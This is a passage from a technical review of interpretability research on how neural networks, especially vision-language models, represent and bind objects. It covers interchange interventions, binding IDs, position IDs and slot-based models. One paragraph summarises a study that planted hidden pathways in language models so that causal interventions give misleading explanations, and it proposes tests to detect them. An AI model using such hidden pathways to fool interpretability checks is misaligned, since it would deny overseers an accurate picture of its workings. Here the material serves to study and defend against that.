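A more basic objection concerns the map that DAS learns. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function instead of a rotation, it can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible answer. Because the activations then identify both inputs, an unrestricted map can in effect look up the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and produce activations that make the network give that answer.

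This also happens in practice. One of their tasks, which has the same structure as the harder task above, is to decide whether two items match, whether two others match, and whether those judgements agree. With a flexible map, an untrained network reached over 80% interchange accuracy on this task, and untrained language models reached 100% on the task with two names. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had learned the task.

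The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training set. This suggests that testing maps on new names is a useful safeguard, because a map that has captured how the network represents names should work for those too.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the problem as one of deciding which operations may count as evidence that a network implements an algorithm. It notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. A linear map is therefore a reasonable default, though it is not guaranteed to work.

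Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a language model choose "is" or "are" according to whether the subject of a sentence was a man or a woman, which is not a rule of English. Their map joined a direction that separates the two genders to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. They worked in the residual stream, so choosing that location does not by itself prevent the problem. Their map could stretch two of the coordinates after rotating them. Rotations alone were less effective, but the paper proves that they can produce the same kind of false feature under stricter conditions.

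The paper's second case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The researchers found a two-dimensional subspace where swapping activations changed the model's sums as if it had carried a one or failed to. But deleting that subspace reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The simpler explanation is that the model hardly used the subspace, though it may have compensated for the loss.

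### What a convincing swap needs

Swaps can also put a network into states that ordinary inputs never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with three common methods, including DAS. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how much this matters by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence but could respond to an intervention. When the pathways produced visibly unusual activity in individual neurons, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task about "he" and "she" depended mainly on them.

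Checking whether the altered vector looked natural didn't help, because the misleading swaps on this task often lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. A better test was to keep each later neuron within its usual range and see whether the effect persisted, although this often missed pathways that used unusual combinations of normal values.

In unmodified models, the same test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, so the problem may be uncommon in practice. However, the test would have missed most cases of the subtler kind.

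These results suggest five controls, only some of which Lepori and colleagues report:

| Control | What it helps to rule out | In the same–different experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps in both directions and from the wrong object | General damage, or a change to both objects | Yes |
| New values in the test swaps | A map that has memorised particular values | New images, but the same 16 shapes and colours |
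| The same search in an untrained network | A map that solves the task itself | No, but swaps worked less well in the network trained from scratch |
| Deleting the subspace, and random ones of equal size | A subspace that can steer the answer but is not needed | No |
| Keeping later activity within its normal range | A pathway that ordinary pictures never use | No |

The missing controls matter, but the task itself helps rule out some false features. Swapping brown into an object should produce "same" if the other object is brown and "different" if it is orange. A false feature that always linked brown to one answer would fail in half of these cases. The swap can succeed in both only if it changes something that later layers compare with the other object's colour.

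More varied questions would make a shortcut even less likely. If an experimenter edits the activations of a network trained on CLEVR to change one red cube to blue, the network's count of red things should fall by one, its count of blue things rise by one, and its count of cubes stay the same.

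## Do vision-language models keep track of objects by position?

An experimenter who wants to make a network treat one of several red cubes as blue first has to find what the network uses to pick out that cube. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, seem to pick out objects mainly by position. Researchers have found internal signals for an object's position and can edit them to make a model answer about a different object. It is less clear whether these signals represent the objects themselves or only their locations.

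### Binding IDs in language models

The idea comes from models that process only text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one at every layer. If the text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France to answer which city Bob lives in. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model adds a label, called a binding ID, to the vector of each name and each country. Alice and France share one label, Bob and Thailand share another, and the labels carry no information about the people or countries.

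If so, the vector for country $a$ in pair number $k$ is a sum of two parts, one for the country and one for the label:

$$\Gamma(a,k)=f(a)+b(k).$$

The researchers couldn't observe the labels directly, but they could estimate the difference $\Delta=b(1)-b(0)$. They took the vectors of countries in second place, subtracted those of countries in first place and averaged over 500 samples, so that the countries themselves cancelled out. Then they added $\Delta$ to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand:

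$$f(\text{France})+b(0)+\Delta=f(\text{France})+b(1),$$

$$f(\text{Thailand})+b(1)-\Delta=f(\text{Thailand})+b(0).$$

France now has Bob's label and Thailand has Alice's. The model should therefore answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the text is unchanged. If the experimenters also swap the labels on the two names, the changes should cancel and the original answers should return. These are the results for LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion weights:

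| Labels swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The score compares only the two cities, so a result near zero means that the model switched to the other city. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher. The experiment that shuffled the binding signal in DINOv2 had no such control, so this result is much easier to interpret.

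The labels also work across tasks. With three pairs instead of two, labels estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large model they tested in two families used binding IDs, but they also found a question-answering task that relied on a different mechanism.

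A label can be free of content and still encode order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a subspace that mainly encodes whether an entity came first, second or third in the text, and found that it plays a crucial role in binding. Yet Feng and Steinhardt had swapped the position codes of the two names with almost no effect on the answers. The two results are compatible if the model assigns labels by order while processing the text and later matches them regardless of where their vectors are.

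### From a description to a place to a colour

A vision-language model puts a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, in front of a language model. The encoder's output becomes a series of image tokens, each covering a small square of the picture, and the language model processes them together with the words. An object often spans several image tokens, and the input doesn't indicate which tokens belong to the same object.

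Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, examined seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. In their main task, the model receives a picture of coloured shapes and a sentence that describes all but one of them, and has to complete the sentence by describing the missing one. They found three sets of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. ID retrieval heads match each description in the sentence to a region of the picture and transfer a code for its location, the position ID, to the words.
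2. ID selection heads, at the end of the sentence, compute the position ID of the object that the sentence hasn't mentioned.
3. Feature retrieval heads use this ID to find the object's image tokens and extract its colour and shape.

In Qwen2-VL, these heads are mostly in layers 12–16, 18–19 and 20–27. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that visual information reaches the answer both through the words of the question and directly from the image tokens.

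An interchange intervention can show whether the selection heads pass on an object's position or its description. Suppose a picture has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the sentence mentions the orange one, so the correct completion is "purple triangle". A second picture, the source, has the triangles in swapped positions, but the sentence and the correct completion are the same. The experimenters copy a selection head's output from the source run into the original run. If the output encodes "purple triangle", the model's answer should not change. If it encodes "the one on the left", the model should retrieve the object on the left of the original picture and repeat "orange triangle", which is wrong for both pictures. Assouel and colleagues identified the selection heads by how strongly this intervention pushed the model towards the repeated answer.

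The researchers then tested edits on 200 photorealistic pictures, each with two animals of different colours. They estimated the average ID for "left" and for "right", subtracted one and added the other. The edit produced the predicted colour more than 79% of the time in all seven models and at each of the three stages. This figure is for the best combination of edit strength and number of heads, so it is probably a little high.

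A preliminary version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), gives the clearest evidence about where the IDs are stored. Attention scores matches between tokens by comparing a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from each of the others. The researchers asked Qwen2-VL for the colour of one of four shapes and swapped the position component of that shape's keys with another's. The model gave the other shape's colour 93% to 99% of the time when they made the swap in the layers with feature retrieval heads, and much less often in earlier layers. In the later paper, Assouel and colleagues made a similar edit before the language model applied its own position code to the keys, so that code can't explain the effect, though the vision encoder's position code still could.

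The same heads seem to matter for counting. Switching off the 250 highest-scoring heads of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, out of 2,560, reduced its counting accuracy to zero, while switching off the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. The lowest-scoring heads may do little for any task, though, so switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

### Where the order comes from

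The position IDs could originate in the vision encoder or the language model. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced them using pictures of three squares in a row or column and questions such as "What colour is the square to the left of the green one?"

They first trained a probe to predict whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right from its image tokens just after the vision encoder. The probe was almost perfect on new pictures. But when they applied it to the empty background, it also labelled the tokens above and below the left square as "left", so its predictions formed vertical strips across the picture.

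Qwen2-VL-7B uses these strips of background when it answers. The researchers replaced the left square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour from the right-hand side of another picture, and made the opposite swap for the right square. Changing only the squares' tokens did not reliably affect the answer. When they replaced the background strips as well, the model switched to the colour on the opposite side. The main position signal is therefore tied to a region of the picture rather than specifically to the object in it.

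The strips probably result from how the encoder handles position. In Gemma 3, every patch starts with a code for its location, and the strips are present before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses position only within attention, and its strips take five to ten layers to form.

The signal contains more than location. Cui and colleagues also used two layouts, one shifted so that the right-hand square of the first was exactly where the left-hand square of the second was. A probe that used only location would give both squares the same label, so it could label at most five of the six squares correctly, or 83%. At the input to Gemma's encoder, where patches haven't yet exchanged information, a probe trained on both layouts scored 81%. By layer 10 it scored 99%, so the encoder must have added information about the square's place in the row. A probe trained on only one layout mostly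 failed on the other, which shows that the signal still includes absolute location.

The language model provides a second source of position information. To isolate it, the researchers replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. After this replacement, swapping only the squares' tokens did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The language model had built an order code in the squares' tokens, and this code was almost entirely relative. In most of the five models, it serves mainly as a backup. Pixtral, which seems to depend on it, answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

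The difference between the tasks likely explains why swapping squares had only a weak effect while the key swaps in the other study succeeded. A model only has to retrieve features from the right tokens to find the colour of the circle, and editing those tokens' keys can redirect it. It also has to work out the layout to find what is to the left of the green square, and the background provides plenty of information about the layout.

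### What amplifying the signal does

If the order signal is too weak in some pictures, strengthening it should correct mistakes. Cui and colleagues tested this on photographs from COCO, with questions such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the newspaper. They added the probe's directions to every image token, so they didn't need to know where the objects were. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it both times when asked with the two options in each order, so guessing would score 25%.

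| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | Order directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 57% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 60% | 65% | 82% |

These scores are upper limits because, for each photograph, the researchers picked an edit strength that gave the correct answer if any did, and they assumed that all previously correct answers stayed correct. In a stricter test, they chose the strength on one group of failures and applied it to another. For horizontal and vertical relations combined, the order directions corrected 35% of the remaining failures in Qwen2-VL 2B and 24% in Gemma, compared with 17% and 11% for random directions. The signal clearly matters in photographs, but the practical gain is much smaller than the scores in the table.

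Directions trained on horizontal pairs also corrected a third of Qwen2-VL 2B's vertical failures, almost as many as directions trained on vertical pairs. So part of the code may stand for "first" and "second" in general, much like the order code in text.

### Errors in crowded scenes

Campbell and colleagues (2024) linked many failures of vision-language models to trouble with binding. The models did badly on counting and visual search and made more mistakes when a picture had more objects or when objects shared features. These conditions also interfere with binding in human vision.

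Position IDs suggest a reason. The first stage has to find an object from its description. If a picture contains a red square, a red circle and a blue square, the description "red square" partly matches all three, and the heads may retrieve a mixture of their locations. Assouel and colleagues did find that the vectors encoded position less accurately when objects shared colours and shapes. To test whether this caused the errors, they averaged the selection heads' output for each grid position over successful trials with distinct objects, and inserted it when the model processed pictures with shared features. The last column gives the proportion of the lost accuracy that this restored:

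| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared, with inserted IDs | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Poor position IDs therefore cause some of the errors. But inserting the ID for the missing object's true position supplies the result of the first two stages, and half or more of the loss remains. Either the inserted ID, an average, is a poor substitute for a natural one, or many errors arise when the model retrieves the features.

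To examine the interference more closely, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, recorded Qwen2.5-VL 7B's vectors for single coloured letters and compared the similarities between them with two predictions. If the model represents colour and shape separately, a green T should be moderately similar to a green L. If it has a distinct code for each combination, a green T should be no more similar to a green L than to a red L. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the first prediction and 0.63 with the second. Representing colour and shape separately lets a network describe new combinations, but it also makes objects with a common feature easy to confuse. In pictures of 50 letters, attention went mainly to distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target.

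People can avoid this interference by attending to one object at a time, and some models learn to do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates before they answer. Molmo, a model trained to point in this way, concentrates its attention on one object after another. When researchers replaced its attention at one step with its attention from a later step, it continued from the later object and skipped the objects in between.

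They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B to search for a letter of a given colour. One answered directly, and the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. Both were almost perfect with one target in the picture. With several targets, which should make the search easier, only the listing version still did well. After training to count up to ten objects, the listing version could also count 11 to 15, while the direct version scored 0%. That 0% is hard to interpret because the direct version had never produced a number above ten in training. The search result doesn't have this problem, since the answer is always true or false. On photographs, both versions had difficulty counting even within the range they had trained on.

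This comparison is directly relevant to the 2017 claim. The direct version learned the new task only from answers, while the pointing version was also given the objects' locations and features. Training on answers alone produced a method that worked on pictures like those in training but failed on easier ones. Like other results from pretrained models, though, this is only indirect evidence about a relation network.

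Newer models rarely make the simplest spatial errors. On questions about where one object is relative to another in COCO photographs, Cui and colleagues measured 96.1% accuracy for Qwen2-VL 7B and 98.6% for the newer Qwen3-VL 8B, which left too few failures for a useful test of amplification. Those questions mostly involve two different objects, so the scores don't show how well Qwen3-VL performs on a dense grid of shapes that share colours.

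### An index for things or for places?

A position ID lets the model refer to one thing among several without describing it, and then retrieve that thing's features. It shares this property with the object file, the temporary record that Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed for human vision. But an object file stays with its object when the object moves, whereas a position ID might stay with the location.

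The strips of background are evidence for a place code, but the relative order codes are evidence for something closer to an object code, because a square can only be third in a row if the network has in some way separated the row into three items. In tests with shifted grids, Assouel and colleagues also found that Qwen models mostly encode an object's position relative to the other objects, while LLaVA models showed a weaker preference for relative position. However, the shapes were compact and well separated, so a network could put them in order by detecting patches that differ from the background, without grouping the parts of a complex object.

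Four kinds of picture would separate the two interpretations better:

| Picture | If the ID marks a place | If the ID marks an object |
|---|---|---|
| A cat partly behind a chair | IDs change gradually across the boundary | IDs change where the cat ends and the chair begins |
| Two identical cars that change places between video frames | Each ID stays on its side | Each ID moves with its car |
| A small disc in the centre of a ring | Disc and ring have nearly the same ID | Disc and ring have different IDs |
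| A dog whose middle is behind a post | The two visible parts have different IDs | Both parts have the same ID |

Two existing experiments come close to testing whether vision-language models track objects by more than their position in the image. Assouel and colleagues used photorealistic scenes of two animals, in which one thing can hide another, but one animal was always clearly to the left, so a model could tell them apart by position. Cui and colleagues amplified the order signal for questions about whether one object was in front of or behind another. With the strength chosen on other failures, this corrected 70% of 20 failures in Qwen2-VL 2B, compared with 30% for random directions. But in photographs taken from slightly above, nearer objects usually appear lower in the picture, so position could be enough here too.

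*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models add a spatial ID to the vectors of words for objects, and that video models have a similar ID for time. A model could represent where and when a car appeared without representing it as the same car from an earlier frame. A direct test would use a video in which two similar-looking cars cross paths. It would estimate one car's ID before they cross, insert it afterwards, and check whether the model describes the same car or the one now in its old place. The cars would need to differ in something that happened earlier, such as which one had stopped at a light, so that the description could distinguish them.

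The disc and the ring would test how finely the IDs can distinguish objects. In text, Feng and Steinhardt found that accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when they made two binding IDs nearly equal. If position IDs behave the same way, swapping the IDs of a disc and its ring should have little effect, and the model should often confuse their colours. If it can keep the colours apart, it must have another way to tell the objects apart.

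Even to avoid counting an object twice, Molmo doesn't need a record of each object. It goes through a picture in a fixed order, and after the researchers swapped its attention between two steps, it eventually continued from the object furthest along in that order that it had already counted. It would only need to track how far it had got to do this.

A model's training may also affect what it uses as an index. In *Seeing to Generalize*, a small transformer that learned a retrieval task from text alone scored 37.2% on text outside its training range. After further training on a version of the task made of image tokens, it scored 69.5% on the same kind of text. The paper attributes the improvement to a change from positional to symbolic binding.

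The CLEVR relation network has a built-in position index because it attaches coordinates to every cell. Swapping the coordinates of two groups of cells would show how much its answers depend on this index, but a successful swap would fit a network that tracks places just as well as one that tracks objects.

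## Do networks that are given separate objects behave differently?

If a relation network learns to represent objects from training on answers alone, giving it separate objects should add little. Separate objects added little on CLEVR, where the relation network of Santoro and colleagues scored 96.4% when each solid had its own row in a table and 95.5% from pictures. But CLEVR's test pictures come from the same generator as its training pictures. Separate objects often help much more on tasks with new objects or too many arrangements to memorise, though it is harder to tell whether the networks that did worse lacked object representations or something else.

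### Same or different

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained a relation network to judge whether two Sort-of-CLEVR objects had the same colour and shape. The dataset's two shapes and six colours make 12 kinds of object. They made 12 training sets, each missing one kind, and tested each network on pictures that contained the missing kind. If the missing kind was a cyan square, the network had still seen cyan circles and green squares in training.

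Average accuracy rose to about 90% on the training pictures but stayed at chance on the left-out kind. A network that had memorised the 11 matching pairs would produce this result, because it would classify two cyan squares as "different", along with everything else unfamiliar.

Each final cell in this relation network depended on a window 125 pixels wide, compared with 31 pixels in the CLEVR model, because its four convolutional layers had 5×5 kernels and strides of 3, 3, 2 and 2. The picture was only 128 pixels wide, so a cell near the middle of the grid received most of it, usually including both shapes. The network had little chance of keeping the shapes in separate cells, so its failure is weaker evidence about the CLEVR model.

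In a second task, each picture contained two small squares of 4×4 random black and white pixels. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such patterns, which form far too many pairs to memorise. Kim and colleagues compared the relation network with a "Siamese" network, which receives each item in a separate picture, at its original position. Two copies of one convolutional network process the pictures, and a classifier receives both results. The researchers varied the width of the area where items could appear from 30 to 180 pixels, and ran each network ten times on 20 million pictures.

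The relation network learned less often and less well as the area grew, and at 180 pixels it failed in all ten runs. The Siamese network learned within 5 million pictures at every size. The researchers suggest that an ordinary convolutional network compares two items by subtracting one region of the picture from another. This requires a different filter for every relative arrangement of the items, and the number of arrangements grows with the area. When the items arrive separately, the classifier can compare the same two inputs every time.

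This is a clear benefit from separate objects, and it counts against the idea that answer-only training reliably produces them. But the Siamese design also fixes the number of items at two and gives the classifier the right pair to compare, so it changes the comparison stage as well as the representation. The researchers tested only the relation network on left-out kinds, so we don't know whether the Siamese network would have matched two cyan squares.

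### Built-in places for objects and relations

PrediNet gives objects and relations their own places in the network without separating the items beforehand. Shanahan, Creswell and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, start from the same kind of list as a relation network, cells with coordinates attached. Each of PrediNet's 32 heads then does the following:

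1. It computes two queries from the whole picture and scores every cell against each of them. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the two weighted sums of cells, $e_1$ and $e_2$, are the head's two "objects".
2. It multiplies both objects by a matrix $W$, which all heads share, and subtracts: $d=e_1W-e_2W$. This gives 16 numbers, one per relation.
3. It outputs the 16 differences and the coordinates of both objects.

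Each number in $d$ is the distance between two things on one learned scale. If the scale were brightness, a zero would mean the two are equally bright. The output of a relation network's $g$ has no such fixed interpretation.

The researchers tested PrediNet on pictures of coloured shapes in a 3×3 grid. Training used shapes made of five small squares, and testing used shapes made of six, in new colours. These are the accuracies on the new shapes after 100,000 training steps:

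| Task | Two-layer MLP | Relation network | Attention | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two objects match? | 96.4% | 73.2% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Do the outer two of three match? | 98.8% | 70.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| Is the top object also in the bottom row? | 94.8% | 61.6% | 88.4% | 98.5% |
| The same, and do the other two in that row differ? | 84.4% | 55.0% | 54.7% | 95.4% |
| Which of colour and shape match? (four answers) | 55.8% | 45.1% | 88.6% | 94.3% |

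PrediNet did best on every task, but the MLP also scored higher than the relation network on every task, even though it receives all the cells at once and has no built-in structure for objects or pairs. The relation network's low scores therefore can't simply be due to a lack of separate objects.

The pictures are 36 pixels wide, and the relation network's cells each cover a window 12 pixels wide, with windows starting 6 pixels apart. If the 3×3 grid fills the picture, nine of the 25 windows coincide exactly with its squares, so each of those nine cells covers one whole object or an empty square. The network would then have had cells of the right size in the right places, yet it still did badly. It may have had trouble comparing them, since it averages over 625 pairs, or it may just have learned slowly. The scores on new shapes alone don't show which explanation is right.

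PrediNet's attention heads also don't always pick out whole objects. Most attended to the centres of single shapes, but some attended to halves or corners, and others spread their attention over the background. On the four-answer task, Shanahan and colleagues removed heads from the trained network and found that a handful of those that attended to the two shapes could match the full network's accuracy. This is good evidence that the network relied mostly on the heads focused on objects.

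PrediNet's representation was also useful beyond its original task. The researchers trained the network to recognise patterns in columns, then froze everything except the final MLP and retrained the MLP on patterns in rows. PrediNet reached 85% accuracy, while the four other networks stayed at chance.

### How slots compete

PrediNet learned what to attend to from answers alone. Slot Attention, which dates from 2020 and underlies most newer object-centric models, usually learns by reconstructing pictures instead. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, and Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, describe how it works:

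1. An image encoder produces a feature vector for each region of the picture.
2. A few slots, typically seven for photographs, start from random or learned values.
3. The model computes a score $a_{nk}$ for how well region $n$ matches slot $k$, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax over the slots:

$$w_{nk}=\frac{e^{a_{nk}}}{\sum_j e^{a_{nj}}}.$$

4. Each slot takes an average of the regions' features, weighted by $w_{nk}$. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous value.
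5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, often three times in all.
6. A decoder draws an appearance and a mask from each slot and combines them into one picture. Training reduces the difference between this picture and the original.

The slots compete because step 3 applies the softmax over slots. Suppose there are two regions and two slots, where slot A's scores for the regions are 3 and 0, and slot B's are 2 and 1. Ordinary attention applies the softmax over regions, so the first region gets a weight of 0.95 in A and 0.73 in B, and both slots mostly describe that region. With the softmax over slots, each region's weights sum to 1 across the two slots. The first region's weights are 0.73 in A and 0.27 in B, and the second region's are 0.27 in A and 0.73 in B, so each slot mostly describes a different region.

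Competition makes the slots divide up the picture, much as the SRN's repeated adjustments separate its cells, but the divisions may not follow objects. For example, a slot could represent the left half of the floor. For photographs, the DINOSAUR model reconstructs the features of a pretrained DINO network instead of the pixels, and DINOSAURv2 does the same with DINOv2.

Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, tested whether these mechanisms help a network learn sameness. They trained six models on pairs of irregular outlines, aiming for about 99% accuracy, then tested them on 14 sets of pictures that followed the same rule but used different-looking shapes, such as arrows or lines.

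Slot Attention, GAMR and OCRA tended to do better than a standard convolutional network on the sets where that network did worst. GAMR attends to one object after another and stores them in an external memory, while OCRA moves an attention window around the picture. But no model did well on all 14 sets.

A sixth model, ESBN, also has an external memory but stayed at chance throughout. Puebla and Bowers found that it could learn the task only when each object was centred in its own picture. The Siamese network also received one object per picture but worked wherever the object appeared, so receiving objects separately is not enough if the rest of the network can't compare them.

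### Slots and large pretrained encoders

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compared 15 kinds of image representation by training 684 transformers to answer questions from them. Two of the image encoders learned from the answers alone. One was a small convolutional network with 16 cells, and the other, MultiCNN, was a set of such networks, each meant to produce a vector for one object. These two scored lowest on all three synthetic datasets, one of which was a version of CLEVR with at most six solids. Increasing the number of training pictures of simple shapes from 40,000 to 320,000 cut most other models' errors by 20% to 40% but hardly helped these two.

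This is weaker evidence against answer-only training than it looks, because the relation network did much better on CLEVR with an even smaller image encoder. Its convolutional layers have about 16,000 weights, compared with about 100,000 in the small network here. One possible reason is that a relation network attaches coordinates to every cell, while the description of the setup here includes a position code for the words but none for the cells. MultiCNN's low scores still suggest that setting aside one vector per object brings little benefit by itself.

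DINOv2 and other large pretrained encoders did about as well as the best slot models, or better, without having a separate vector for each object. Replacing DINOv2's patches with DINOSAURv2's slots improved accuracy on two of the three synthetic datasets. On those two, DINOv2 was clearly less accurate than DINOSAURv2 when a two-layer transformer answered the questions, but nearly as accurate when the transformer had five layers. DINOv2's patches therefore contained the information, but a small network had trouble extracting it.

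Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, ran a more controlled comparison on new combinations of familiar properties. Their version of CLEVRTex, a dataset like CLEVR with realistic surfaces, has 192 combinations of shape, size and material. They reserved 20% for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of all combinations, always with 40,000 pictures. DINOv2 produces 256 vectors per picture and DINOSAURv2 only seven, so the researchers also trained an attention layer to compress DINOv2's output to seven vectors. The table shows accuracy on questions about the reserved combinations:

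| Representation | Layers answering | Trained on 80% | On 40% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 256 vectors | 2 | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| DINOv2, compressed to 7 | 2 | 68.3% | 54.0% | 47.7% |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 2 | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| DINOv2, 256 vectors | 5 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| DINOv2, compressed to 7 | 5 | 78.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 5 | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

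Slots helped most when the answering network was small. At equal size, they beat the compressed patches in every column. With the full 256 vectors and five layers, DINOv2 beat slots on the easiest version, was slightly behind on the middle one and matched them on the hardest.

The advantage of slots was smaller on the two other datasets. On the easiest version of Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match DINOSAURv2, and with three times as much, it scored 3.5 points higher. These figures count only the computation for the answering stage. Kapl and colleagues also trained the slot models to reconstruct features on each dataset's pictures but left DINOv2 unchanged, so some of the slots' benefit may come from familiarity with the pictures rather than from separating objects.

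### Clean masks and good answers

Each slot has a mask showing which part of the picture it covers, and researchers usually judge slot models by how well these masks fit the objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem of producing well-fitting masks is largely solved. HQES, a segmentation network trained on 151,000 pictures with labelled outlines, scored 63.8% for mask overlap on crowded synthetic scenes, compared with 29.9% for the best slot model.

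They then used the masks to supply separate objects. They cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and had CLIP classify the result. The test pictures had backgrounds that could mislead a classifier, and CLIP first had to decide which cut-out to classify:

| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
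| Cut-out chosen by classifiers' confidence | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Cut-out chosen using the correct label | 96.0% | 100% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

(The first two columns give accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures.)

The last row is an upper limit because it uses the correct answer to pick the object. The middle row is more realistic and still shows a very large gain on ImageNet-D, but a loss on ImageNet-9. Separating objects helps when the surroundings are misleading, provided the system can also find the right object. However, none of these tasks requires comparing objects.

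Models with more accurate object masks don't reliably answer questions about photographs better. Singh and colleagues connected slot models to language models and trained each combination to answer questions. FT-DINOSAUR, which also adjusts the DINOv2 encoder, had a mask overlap of 34.5% on COCO photographs, compared with 27.3% for DINOSAURv2. But with Phi-2 as the language model, FT-DINOSAUR scored lower on the VQAv2 questions, at 61.0% compared with 63.8%. DINOv2 itself, which gave the language model 196 vectors instead of seven, scored 71.2%. The language model scored 44.7% when random noise replaced the picture.

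Another test measured whether the slots that most affected an answer covered the relevant objects. Each correct answer earned credit in proportion to how well the slots' masks overlapped those objects. FT-DINOSAUR averaged 33.9%, but only 13.3% when the score used just the slots with the largest gradients. The lower figure is inexact because gradients only measure sensitivity, but it suggests that a slot model can have a reasonable mask for an object and still rely on other slots to answer a question about it.

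Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Slots* that slots had a larger deficit with newer language models. With Vicuna-7B, DINOv2's patches scored 67.4% on RefCOCO, which requires finding the object that a phrase describes, while the best slot model scored 45.1%. Increasing FT-DINOSAUR's slots from seven to 144 raised its score on MME, a broad test of perception, only from 1,436 to 1,453, still below the 1,661 that DINOv2's patches scored.

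To find out whether the masks or the vectors were at fault, Dev and colleagues kept each model's masks but replaced each slot with the average of DINOv2's patch vectors inside its mask:

| Masks from | Vector for each mask | MME | CV-Bench | Object category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | Slot | 1,510 | 56.5% | 62.8% |
| DINOSAURv2 | Patch average | 1,537 | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Slot | 1,436 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
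| FT-DINOSAUR | Patch average | 1,614 | 58.5% | 61.2% |

(CV-Bench tests visual questions, many of them spatial. The last column is the accuracy of a linear probe for each object's category.)

When patch averages were used in both cases, FT-DINOSAUR's better masks led to better answers. Its slots did worse because they lost information about what was inside the masks. By the criteria for an object-like representation, a good mask therefore shows which region a vector covers, but not whether the vector carries the object's features.

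Conversely, networks can answer relational questions well without having one vector per object. DINOv2 spreads each large object over many patches and answers questions about photographs better than the slot models built on it. The MLP in the PrediNet experiments had no separate object vectors and correctly answered 96.4% of the questions about new matching shapes.

Kapl and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Dev and colleagues, but the two groups tested different conditions. Kapl's group used small answering networks and pictures with at most six objects for seven slots. Dev's group used large language models and cluttered photographs, and asked questions that often depend on exact locations. Compressing a picture into a few vectors makes it easier for a small network to use, but discards details that a larger network could have used.

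### What a failure to generalise can mean

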